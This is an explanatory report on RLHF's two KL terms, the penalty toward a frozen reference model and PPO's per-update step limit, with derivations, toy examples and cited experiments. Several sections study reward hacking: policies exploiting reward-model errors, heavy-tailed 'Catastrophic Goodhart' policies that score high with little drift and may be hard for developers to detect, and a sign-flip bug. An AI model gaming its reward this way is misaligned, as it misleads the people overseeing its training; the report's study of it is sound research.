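# The KL penalty to a reference model and the KL limit on each policy update in RLHF

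## What are the two KL terms, and which models do they compare?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments of a language model's answers to train the model further after its initial training on text. It rewards the model for producing answers that people would rate highly. Without a limit, this training can make the model behave very differently from how it did at the start, and sometimes produce nonsense.

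Developers therefore restrain how much training changes the model. The classic setup uses the algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO) and has two restraints, both based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. One restraint compares the model in training with a frozen model, usually the one from which RLHF started. The other compares it with its own version from a few gradient steps earlier. The two are easy to confuse because they share a name and have nearly identical formulas.

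### Policies, rewards and the training loop

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) uses this to treat the model as a policy that reinforcement learning can train. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the prompt x is the situation, the response y is the action, and the model is the policy π(y | x).

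*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic recipe into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions by having it imitate good examples (supervised fine-tuning). They then collect human comparisons between responses and use them to train a reward model, a second network that gives a score r(x, y) to any prompt x and response y. Finally, they run reinforcement learning against that score, repeatedly sampling responses from the current model, scoring them, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring responses more probable.

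*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained models to summarize Reddit posts, fits the reward model so that the gap between two summaries' scores predicts which one a person will prefer. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring summary, and a gap of 2 to an 88% chance. Only gaps matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. The reward model scores only complete summaries.

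A toy case is enough to show how all this works. Take one prompt with just three possible responses:

| Response | Probability under the reference model | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 |

The model that enters RLHF gives its worst answer most of the time and its best answer 5% of the time. Its average reward is 0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.35. These numbers stay fixed below. A real model has far more possible responses, but the same definitions apply.

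### KL divergence

For two distributions P and Q over the same responses, the KL divergence is

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ), summed over all responses y.

The KL divergence is the average, weighted by P, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under P to its probability under Q. It is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

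Suppose training has moved the toy policy from (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) to (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). Response A contributes 0.50 × log(0.50/0.70) = −0.168 to KL(π, π_ref), B contributes 0.055 and C contributes 0.277. The total is 0.164 nats, mostly from C, whose probability has quadrupled. A's negative contribution matters in practice because training code estimates the KL from sampled responses. A single sample of A would give an estimate of log(0.50/0.70) = −0.336, although a KL divergence cannot be negative, and only the average over many samples approaches the true value.

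Swapping the two distributions changes the KL value. For the same pair, KL(π_ref, π) is 0.121 nats, and the difference between the two directions can be much larger. If the policy always answered C, KL(π, π_ref) would be log(1/0.05), or about 3 nats, while KL(π_ref, π) would be infinite, because the reference gives some probability to A and B and the policy gives them none. With the trained model first, usually called the reverse direction, the penalty is large when the model puts substantial probability on text that is unlikely under the reference, as Lambert explains. With the trained model second, usually called the forward direction, the penalty is large when the model gives little probability to text that is likely under the other model. KL is often loosely called a distance, but a true distance would be the same in both directions.

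Anyone reporting a KL figure also needs to state whether it covers one token or a whole response. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratio for the response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. Penalizing every token is therefore the same as penalizing the whole response, provided that later tokens count as much as earlier ones, as they normally do in RLHF. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) states this equivalence.

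The KL value depends heavily on the choice, though. In one set of runs, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a KL of 8 nats from the starting model on 24-token responses. That is a third of a nat per token, which means that on a typical token, the trained model gives the token it samples about 1.4 times the probability that the starting model does. Over the whole response, the factor is e⁸, or roughly 3,000. At the same KL per token, a 1,000-token response would have a KL of about 333 nats. A reported KL of 8 is therefore hard to interpret without the response length.

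### The models in play

Up to five policies can appear in the formulas, though a simple run has only three distinct ones.

| Policy | What it is for | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy, π | The model that RLHF is adjusting | At every gradient step |
| Reference policy, π_ref | The standard of comparison for the whole run | Never: it is frozen |
| Old policy, π_old | The trained model as it stood at the start of the current update | At every iteration |
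| Behaviour policy | Generates the training samples | With the old policy in textbook PPO; otherwise when the sampling machines receive new weights |
| Proximal policy | The recent policy from which the step limit measures movement | With the old policy in textbook PPO; otherwise at a pace the designer sets |

The reference is usually the supervised fine-tuned model. Lambert notes that it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. Whichever model is used, it must stay fixed during the run.

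The old policy is replaced much sooner than the reference model. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), each iteration begins by collecting a batch of samples from π_old. The optimizer then makes several passes over that batch, updating π while π_old stays fixed. At the end of the iteration, the current π becomes the new π_old. With language models, one to four gradient steps per batch is common, according to Lambert.

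When Ziegler and colleagues trained models for tasks such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, the old policy changed at each of about 1,950 iterations, while the reference stayed fixed. They trained on 2 million responses in batches of 1,024, with four gradient steps per batch. Training began from the reference, so π, π_old and π_ref were all the same network at the start. Both restraints therefore measure from the same network during the first update, and from different networks after that.

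*Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021) introduced the terms behaviour policy and proximal policy for two unrelated roles of the old policy in PPO. The behaviour policy is the model that generated the samples. PPO corrects for the difference between this model and the one in training by weighting each sample by the ratio of the current model's probability to the old one's. This correction is right only if the denominator is the probability under the model that generated the sample. The proximal policy is the model from which the algorithm limits movement, and any recent policy can fill this role.

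Textbook PPO doesn't need the distinction. It becomes useful when separate machines do the sampling and the training, because the samples are then several updates out of date by the time the optimizer uses them. Lambert adds that it also matters because the text-generation software and the training software can compute slightly different probabilities even with identical weights.

A PPO run also contains a reward model and a value model, which predicts future reward to make the updates less noisy. These two networks are not policies in this sense, and the KL terms don't compare anything with them.

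### The two terms side by side

The reference penalty belongs to the quantity that training tries to maximize:

maximize the average of r(x, y) − β·KL(π, π_ref).

The step limit is a condition on each separate update:

KL(π_old, π) ≤ δ.

The coefficient β sets how much the average reward must rise, per nat of departure from the reference, for a move to be worthwhile. The moved toy policy, (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), has an average reward of 0.70 and lies 0.164 nats from the reference. At β = 1 it scores 0.536, which is better than the 0.35 for staying at the reference. At β = 3 it scores only 0.208, so staying is better. The number δ limits how far one update may move the policy and doesn't affect the policy's score.

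The two terms also have different origins. Ziegler and colleagues took the idea of a KL penalty toward the starting model from earlier work on music and dialogue. They gave three reasons for it, all about what the finished model should be like. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs varied, and it keeps them within the kinds of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their story-continuation tasks, where people judged only style, the penalty was also part of the task, meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* repeats the first two reasons.

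The step limit is older and was not developed for language models. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) introduced the constraint in this form for reinforcement learning in general, as a way to take larger steps safely. An algorithm of this type improves the policy by maximizing a surrogate objective, which estimates improvement from the old policy's samples. Schulman and colleagues report that repeated optimization on the same samples without a limit often leads to "destructively large policy updates". The usual explanation is that the samples stop being informative once the policy has moved away from the model that produced them. Hilton and colleagues think this is slightly wrong, and that the speed at which the policy changes matters, rather than which model produced the samples. In both explanations, the limit keeps the optimization stable. PPO usually replaces the explicit constraint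 with clipping, which stops rewarding further movement on a sample once its probability has changed by more than a set fraction.

The PPO paper also describes a version of the step limit that uses a penalty, and it writes the strength of that penalty as β. In this report, β always means the strength of the reference penalty.

The order of the arguments is also not a reliable way to tell the two terms apart. In the usual formulas, the trained model comes first in the reference penalty and second in the step limit, and the blog post *From Estimation to Optimization* lists this as one of their differences. But *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the mathematical guarantee behind the step limit holds in either direction, and then uses a step limit with the trained model first. It is safer to check which other model appears in the formula and whether that model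 ever changes.

The reference penalty changes the goal of training. The step limit changes the route by which training gets there.

When a policy stops moving, it equals its own old policy, so KL(π_old, π) is zero and the step limit has no effect. Its KL to the reference is generally not zero, and the penalty still applies in full. The penalty therefore helps determine where the policy settles, at a compromise between earning reward and staying close to the reference. Lambert calls this compromise the optimal policy; this report calls it the anchored optimum, to distinguish it from the policy that would earn the most reward with no penalty. The step limit doesn't cap total movement, because each step is measured from the latest old policy, and 1,950 small steps can add up to a large change. With idealized updates, the step limit affects only the path to the anchored optimum. In a real run,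 with a neural network and a finite budget, the path can also affect where training ends.

For the three responses, β controls how much probability should eventually move from A to B and C, while δ limits how much can move in a single update.

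## How does the penalty to the reference model change the policy being sought?

Without the penalty, the best policy for a prompt always gives the response with the highest reward. With the penalty, the best policy is the anchored optimum, which multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by exp(r/β) and then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

### Deriving the anchored optimum

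Take one prompt x and call the objective J(π). The reward term and the KL term are both averages over responses drawn from π, so they combine into a single average:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) − β·log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ].

Now take −β outside the average and write r/β as the logarithm of exp(r/β):

J(π) = −β·E[ log( π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ].

This is almost a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the denominators, taken over all responses, don't sum to one. Their sum is

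Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β).

Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution,

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π, π*).

Z(x) depends on the reference, the rewards and β, but not on π, so training can change only the last term. That term is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the one best policy, and every other policy scores lower by β·KL(π, π*).

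In *Lecture 10*, Lambert goes through the same steps and calls π* the "reward-tilted reference". He adds that maximizing reward is equivalent to minimizing KL divergence to such a target only when the penalty is included.

The derivation needs Z(x) to be finite. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) ensures this by assuming bounded rewards and finitely many responses. The derivation also assumes that the policy's probabilities can be set freely for every prompt. This isn't quite true of a neural network, because the same parameters shape its answers to many prompts. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) makes this point for a related problem.

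The exponential form also depends on the direction of the KL. With the penalty β·KL(π_ref, π) instead, the best policy is proportional to π_ref / (λ − r), where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

### The three-response example

In the running example, the reference probabilities are (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the weights are 0.70 for A, 0.25·e = 0.680 for B and 0.05·e² = 0.369 for C. Dividing by their sum, 1.749, gives the probabilities (0.400, 0.389, 0.211).

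| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL to the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.350 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.611 | 0.304 | 0.085 | 0.474 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.811 | 0.252 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.350 | 0.517 | 1.385 | 1.106 |
| 0.1 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | > 0.999 | 2.000 | 2.993 |

As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to C. B first gains and then loses, because it beats A but not C.

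At β = 1, the earlier policy (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) scored 0.536 and the anchored optimum scores 0.559. The difference of 0.023 is the KL from the earlier policy to the optimum. At β = 3, moving to (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) was worse than staying at the reference, but the table shows that a smaller move, to (0.611, 0.304, 0.085), scores 0.410, against 0.35 for staying. As long as the rewards differ, some move scores higher than staying at every finite β.

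Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z(x):

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β ).

Under the reference model, B is five times as likely as C. At β = 1, C's extra point of reward divides that ratio by e, so B becomes 1.84 times as likely. Adding a constant to all rewards has no effect, which is useful because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. To keep that scale consistent, Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's responses.

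Suppose a fourth response, D, has a reward of 100 and a reference probability of zero. Its weight is 0·exp(100/β), which is zero for every β. Giving D any probability would make the penalty infinite. Language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, but they give most responses a tiny one, and for those responses the strength of the penalty matters. A response with a reference probability of one in a billion needs a reward of about 20 to become as likely as A at β = 1, but only about 2 at β = 0.1. Training would also have to sample the response at least once to discover its reward.

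### A price on total drift

Instead of penalizing drift from the reference, a developer could set a budget for it: maximize the average reward subject to KL(π, π_ref) ≤ κ. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns this limit into a price by maximizing

E[r] − β·( KL(π, π_ref) − κ ).

The product βκ doesn't depend on the policy, so for any β the best policy is again the anchored optimum. This policy also solves the budget problem whose κ equals the KL at that optimum. In the example, a budget of 0.252 nats and a penalty of β = 1 give the same policy. With a budget above log(1/0.05), about 2.996 nats, the policy can always answer C, and β falls to zero.

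β is the extra reward that a little more drift buys at the optimum. Between the rows for β = 1 and β = 0.5, the average reward rises by 0.574 and the KL by 0.854 nats. That is 0.67 per nat, between the two prices.

The KL budget applies to the whole run rather than to each update, but it limits only the average KL across prompts. With a single β, the policy moves far from the reference on prompts where doing so raises the reward a lot and stays close to it on the others.

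### The reference as a prior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence. The reference is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the anchored optimum is the posterior. In the paper's example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, so at β = 1 the anchored optimum is the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive.

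In the toy case, subtracting 2 from every reward leaves the optimum unchanged. At β = 1, the evidence factors become 0.135 for A, 0.368 for B and 1 for C. If we draw responses from the reference and keep each one with probability equal to its evidence factor, about 24% remain. These consist of A, B and C in the proportions 0.400, 0.389 and 0.211, which match the anchored optimum, so filtering produces it without any training. Korbak and colleagues describe filtering as one way to sample from such a posterior, and RLHF as a way to train a network to approximate it.

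They use this view to argue that the penalty does more than guard against bad rewards. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, a policy that maximized it alone would collapse onto the top-scoring text, and people rarely want a model that can write only one thing. They admit one could argue that only the best output matters for translation or summarization, but they reply that a full distribution still shows how uncertain the model is.

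The Bayesian view also separates two kinds of failure. The target policy, which the reference penalty helps to define, may be the wrong one, or training may fail to reach it.

Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β. It also doesn't explain why average reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL during training, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022. The formula partly explains this. Suppose the rewards of the reference's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Reweighting the reference by exp(r/β) then raises the average reward by σ²/β and produces a KL of σ²/(2β²) nats, so the gain is σ·√(2·KL). This describes the anchored optima as β decreases, but it doesn't explain why the policies in the middle of a training run should lie close to those optima.

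### From melodies to language models

The penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent earns rewards but is penalized for departing from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied KL control to networks that generate sequences in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, froze one copy, and used reinforcement learning to teach another copy some rules of composition. Their objective was E[r]/c − KL(π, π_ref), which has the same optimum as the objective used in RLHF, with c in place of β.

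The rules described good music incompletely, and the frozen network was meant to supply the rest. When Jaques and colleagues trained a model on the rules alone, it lost nearly everything it had learned from the songs. The frozen network gave that model's notes a typical probability of 0.026, about what random choice among the 38 possible actions would produce. All three versions that used the frozen network scored higher on this measure.

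Ψ-learning, one of the methods Jaques and colleagues adapted, originally used the policy from the previous iteration as its prior. It solved the original reward problem gradually, much as a method with a limit on each policy update does. Jaques and colleagues replaced that prior with a fixed model, which left the mathematics nearly the same but changed the problem being solved and its solution.

Ziegler and colleagues followed them and trained language models with PPO on the modified reward

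R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β·log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

Averaged over the policy's own responses, the second term is −β·KL(π, π_ref). This is the sum of β times the policy's entropy, which rewards variety, and β times the average of log π_ref, which rewards text that the starting model would plausibly have written. The log π_ref part serves the other purposes they gave for the penalty, which were coherent text and valid reward scores. Entropy alone was not enough to achieve these. When an entropy bonus replaced the penalty, their model wrote gibberish that a sentiment classifier rated 99.97% positive.

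They also checked how close PPO comes to the anchored optimum, using a 124-million-parameter model and a reward they knew exactly, the score of a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. To estimate the optimum's average reward, they sampled many continuations from the starting model and weighted each by exp(r/β). After their usual 2 million training episodes, PPO's reward was well below the optimum at the same KL, but longer training mostly closed the gap.

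The formula therefore describes the optimal policy, but an ordinary run can stop well short of it. The check worked only at moderate KL. At 20 nats, the optimal policy's typical responses are e²⁰ (about 500 million) times as likely as they are under the starting model, so sampling from the starting model would almost never produce them.

### Does the penalty protect against errors in the reward model?

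Suppose the reward model in the toy case is wrong about C, and people would give it −1 instead of 2. True average quality is 0.20 under the reference, 0.219 at the anchored optimum for β = 3, 0.177 at β = 1, and −0.167 at β = 0.5. The average score from the reward model rises as β falls, even as true quality drops, which is overoptimization. A strong penalty keeps the damage small and allows a slight gain, because the reward model is right about B. But C is more likely than under the reference at every β.

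*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, concludes from the ratio formula that if two outputs are equally likely under the reference, the reward model alone determines which one the policy favors, even when it ranks them wrongly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) similarly concludes that, for models trained on automatically checked answers, staying close to the reference limits how much the probability of a hack (an output that earns undeserved reward) can change. But the penalty doesn't depend on which answers are correct.

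That limit can be loose. If a hack has a probability of one in a million under the reference, a policy can raise it to about 63% while staying within a KL of 8 nats, the target Ziegler and colleagues used in one set of runs. *ARMOR* (2026) attributes this weakness to the direction of the KL. Abandoning most of what the reference would write adds little to the penalty, so a policy can collapse onto a few shortcuts if the reference already gives them some probability.

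Jaques and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a network to design drug-like molecules. The network exploited the reward by repeatedly producing a single nitrogen atom or long chains of carbon, so they added penalties by hand to stop it. Even then, it favoured simple, carbon-rich molecules, partly because carbon was very likely under the reference model.

A bug in the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues illustrates the same point more starkly. It flipped the sign of the reward, but a second flip in the penalty kept the model close to natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write such text fluently whatever the prompt.

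### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for some kinds of error in the reward model, the penalty gives no protection. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the reward model's score as true utility plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. For example, a tail of 1/t³ is heavy and a tail of e^(−t) is light.

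The proof constructs a policy that scores very high while barely moving:

1. Pick a high threshold t, and let p be the probability that a response from the reference scores above it.
2. Scale up all the responses above t by the same factor, so that their total probability becomes c/t for some constant c. Scale down the rest evenly.
3. The boosted responses add roughly c or more to the average score, since each scores at least t.
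4. The KL from the reference is about (c/t)·log( (c/t)/p ).

Take c = 10. With a tail of 1/t³, the move requires 0.15 nats at t = 1,000 and only 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000. With a tail of e^(−t), it requires about 10 nats at either threshold. Under a heavy tail, a policy can therefore reach any average score with almost no KL, by behaving like the reference nearly all the time and occasionally producing something with an extremely high score. If true utility is light-tailed, such a small KL also leaves utility almost the same as under the reference.

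The derivation fails at the step that treats Z(x) as a finite constant. A heavy tail makes Z(x) infinite for every β, so no anchored optimum exists. The result reverses when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility. The true utility of the optimum then grows without limit as β falls, if true utility has no upper bound.

A real model with a limited response length has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards are bounded and the anchored optimum exists. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, but a reward can still behave like a heavy-tailed one over the range that matters. They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light tails. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored unusually high. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward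 by less than 0.03.

Kwa and colleagues also note that their low-KL policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training may well find others. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post presenting the same argument, objected that developers would notice, because the model would have to produce some of the extreme responses during training and rewards that large would stand out. The post's author accepted the criticism and revised the claim to say that detection could be "difficult" rather than "impossible". The remaining worry was about future training methods that are harder to inspect.

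Light tails don't guarantee a good outcome either, because the theorem for that case also requires errors to be independent of true utility. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent in practice, which would explain why researchers see overoptimization with reward models whose tails look light. They conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case, but it can distort the task. A trading system whose reward has a ceiling gets the same reward for a large gain as for an enormous one if both reach the ceiling. Other remedies replace the KL divergence. The blog post suggests capping how much more likely any action may become. A cap of 100 on whole responses would limit the probability of the one-in-a-million hack to one in ten thousand, whereas a KL budget of 8 nats allows 63%. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic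 Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that a penalty based on Rényi divergence, a relative of KL, prevents unlimited reward inflation at a fixed budget for a broad class of heavy tails.

### Limiting the damage or repairing the reward

All these remedies leave the reward model's mistakes in place. Wang and colleagues object that such safeguards "suppress potentially valuable improvement" and draw attention away from what the objective should be. Their method has no explicit KL penalty in the objective and instead adds a bonus to the reward to hedge against errors. Scored by a separate "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgment, their method peaked at 1.43, against 1.20 for PPO.

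The case for keeping the penalty is partly practical. Wang and colleagues themselves say that improving the reward model usually takes more data, more models or more stages of training. Hedging can also backfire. In their benchmark, a standard method that optimizes for the worst plausible reward reached only 0.79. Developers can also keep the penalty and improve the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues did this in some runs, retraining the reward model 19 times on fresh human comparisons, many of them between the current policy's responses.

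The penalty's usefulness therefore depends on how easily the policy can exploit the reward. Lambert considers rewards from automatic checks much less prone to overoptimization than learned reward models, and many developers who train reasoning models on these checks have dropped the penalty.

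## How does the limit on each update work, and why does it leave the optimum where it was?

The step limit keeps each new policy close enough to the old one that the old policy's samples remain reliable for the update, but it cannot stop training from reaching the highest reward. The derivations below leave out the reference penalty to isolate the effect of the step limit. Without that penalty, the best policy in the three-response example always answers C.

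### Why old samples are reliable only nearby

PPO weights each sample by the ratio w = π/π_old to correct for how the policy has changed since sampling, so a response that has become twice as likely counts twice as much.

PPO applies these weights to advantages rather than raw rewards. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the old policy's average reward. If the old policy is the reference from the toy case, which earns 0.35 on average, the advantages are −0.35 for A, 0.65 for B and 1.65 for C. The surrogate objective is the weighted average over samples from the old policy:

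L(π) = E[ w · advantage ].

The surrogate objective is zero at the old policy, and elsewhere it estimates how much the average reward would change. The estimate gets worse as the policy moves away from the old one, partly because of sampling error. For example, suppose the old policy is the reference, which answers C 5% of the time, and C has a reward of 2. A policy that always answers C then has a true average reward of 2. When that average is estimated from 20 responses sampled from the reference, each C gets a weight of 20, so the estimate is twice the number of Cs in the batch. It is 0 in the 36% of batches that contain no C, and 6 in a batch that contains three.

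The other reason is that a language model writes one token at a time. The surrogate measures each token's advantage after beginnings that the old policy wrote, but a changed policy would write different beginnings. Suppose a model can add a joke at two points in a response, each time with probability p, and the reward is 1 for exactly one joke and 0 otherwise. The true average reward is 2p(1 − p), but if the old policy had p = 0.1, the surrogate estimate is 0.02 + 1.6p.

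| p | True average reward | Surrogate estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (old policy) | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| 0.12 | 0.211 | 0.212 |
| 0.30 | 0.420 | 0.500 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.820 |
| 1.00 | 0.000 | 1.620 |

The old policy usually leaves out the first joke, so adding the second one usually raises the reward. The surrogate is computed as if this were also true of new policies, even those that usually include the first joke. Maximizing it therefore produces both jokes every time and a true reward of zero.

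*Trust Region Policy Optimization* states the general fact that the table illustrates. The surrogate and the true objective have the same value and slope at the old policy, so a small enough step that improves one also improves the other. The slope alone doesn't determine how small the step must be.

### From a guarantee to a practical limit

The paper's main theorem supplies the missing information. Write V(π) for the true average reward. Then

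V(π) ≥ V(π_old) + L(π) − K·max KL(π_old, π),

where the maximum runs over all situations the policy can face. At the old policy, the right-hand side equals V(π_old). A new policy that maximizes the right-hand side therefore scores at least V(π_old) there, and its true reward is at least as high as that score. Repeating this update can never make the policy worse.

The proof first bounds the error by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. That distance is the same in both directions, and Pinsker's inequality bounds it in terms of the KL in either direction. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* points out that the guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the order of the KL's arguments.

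The difficulty is that K is very large. It equals 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest advantage, where γ is the discount factor, the value of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. At γ = 0.99, K is 39,600 times the largest advantage, and the policy could hardly change. RLHF usually doesn't discount rewards, so γ = 1 and the expression is infinite.

The practical algorithm, TRPO, therefore drops the penalty and maximizes L(π) subject to KL(π_old, π) ≤ δ. It also averages the KL over situations, because a separate constraint for each situation would be impractical. Both changes weaken the theorem's guarantee, which already assumed that the advantages were known exactly. In the paper's simulated locomotion experiments, δ was 0.01. TRPO learned every task, while a closely related method with a fixed penalty weight did well on the two easier tasks but never learned to hop or walk forward.

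TRPO solves its constrained problem with second-order approximations and a line search. Schulman and colleagues wanted an objective that ordinary gradient steps could optimize, and they tested two replacements, clipping and a return to a penalty. The penalty version maximizes L(π) − (1/η)·KL(π_old, π), with a weight 1/η that is either fixed or adjusted after each update.

### Clipping, case by case

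The clipped objective is

E[ min( w·advantage, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·advantage ) ],

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of it. At ε = 0.2 the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The table uses advantages of +1 and −1.

| Advantage | Ratio w | Unclipped value | Clipped value | Minimum | Does the sample still affect the gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Yes |
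| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Yes |
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | No |
| −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | Yes |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Yes |

Clipping stops a good response from contributing to the gradient once it has become 20% more likely, and a bad one once it has become 20% less likely. On the first gradient step after sampling, every probability ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect.

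The minimum matters when a sample has moved the wrong way. Gradient steps on other samples can push a good response's ratio down to 0.7. Its clipped value is then a constant 0.8, so clipping alone would leave no gradient to raise the ratio again. The minimum selects the unclipped 0.7, which has a gradient. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried clipping without the minimum in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found that it performed extremely badly.

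The clipped objective is a lower bound on the surrogate, which Schulman and colleagues call a pessimistic bound. *PPO in the Fisher-Rao geometry* (2025) points out that it is not a lower bound on true performance, so it doesn't guarantee improvement the way TRPO's theorem does. The joke example confirms this at p = 0.12, where every ratio is within the clip range. The clipped objective therefore equals the surrogate, and its estimate of 0.212 is already slightly above the true 0.211.

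Clipping doesn't limit the KL either. In the toy case, when the update starts from the reference, the clipped objective is at its maximum whenever the probability of A is at most 0.56, that of B is at least 0.30 and that of C is at least 0.06. The policies (0.56, 0.38, 0.06) and (0, 0.30, 0.70) therefore score the same, but the KL from the old policy to the second is infinite because the second gives A zero probability. Wang, He and colleagues prove more generally that with three or more actions, the KL can be infinite even if the sampled action's ratio stays within the clipping range.

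The policy usually doesn't go that far because the gradient vanishes once all the samples have reached their limits, and because PPO takes only a few steps. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) shows that if PPO takes N steps with learning rate α and caps the length of each gradient at c, the network's parameters cannot move further than N·α·c in one update.

### Clipping as a KL penalty with a separate weight for each sample

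Colletti and Holzinger (2026) prove in *KLip-PPO* that a KL penalty can reproduce the gradient of the clipped objective exactly if each sample has its own penalty weight. Researchers had long treated clipping and the KL penalty as rival algorithms.

When PPO estimates KL(π_old, π) from samples, the only part that changes during the update is −log π for each sampled response. Colletti and Holzinger give this term a weight of zero on every sample that still affects the clipped gradient. On the others, they set the weight to −w·advantage and recompute it at each gradient step. This cancels the sample's contribution to the surrogate's gradient, as clipping does. For a sampled C with a ratio of 1.5, the weight is −1.5 × 1.65 = −2.475. For a sampled A with a ratio of 0.7, it is 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.245.

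The identity holds everywhere except at the clip boundaries, where the clipped objective has a kink. The identity is unsurprising because, for a single sample, the gradients of the surrogate and the penalty both point along the gradient of log π, so some weight will always make them cancel. Unlike the weights of an ordinary KL penalty, these weights can be negative.

The result is still useful because it shows how the two methods differ. An ordinary penalty applies one weight to the whole batch, so a weight strong enough to restrain a few runaway samples also restrains all the others. Colletti and Holzinger trained agents on five simulated locomotion tasks and two simpler ones, with five random seeds each. Clipping and their per-sample penalty had identical returns, as the theorem requires. On the four-legged Ant task, both earned 2,193, compared with 159 for an adaptive single weight and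 16 for a fixed one. On the Humanoid task, the returns were 660, 553 and 342, respectively. The single weights were competitive on the easier tasks, and on HalfCheetah, a running task, both had higher average returns than clipping.

The KL in this result is measured from the old policy, so the equivalence is no reason to think that clipping can replace a KL penalty to the reference model.

### How much the limit matters in practice

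Schulman and colleagues compared the alternatives on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds and a million timesteps per run. They rescaled the scores on each task so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, then averaged over the 21 runs.

| Step limit | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
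| Adaptive KL penalty, best of three targets | 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty, best of four weights | 0.72 |

Having some limit rather than none made a far larger difference than the choice of limit. The negative average comes from one task, HalfCheetah, where unrestricted training ended well below the random policy. The differences between the limits are harder to interpret because they are modest, each task was run with three seeds, and the published comparison includes no error estimates. The policies in all of these tasks are small networks, not language models, and they control simulated bodies.

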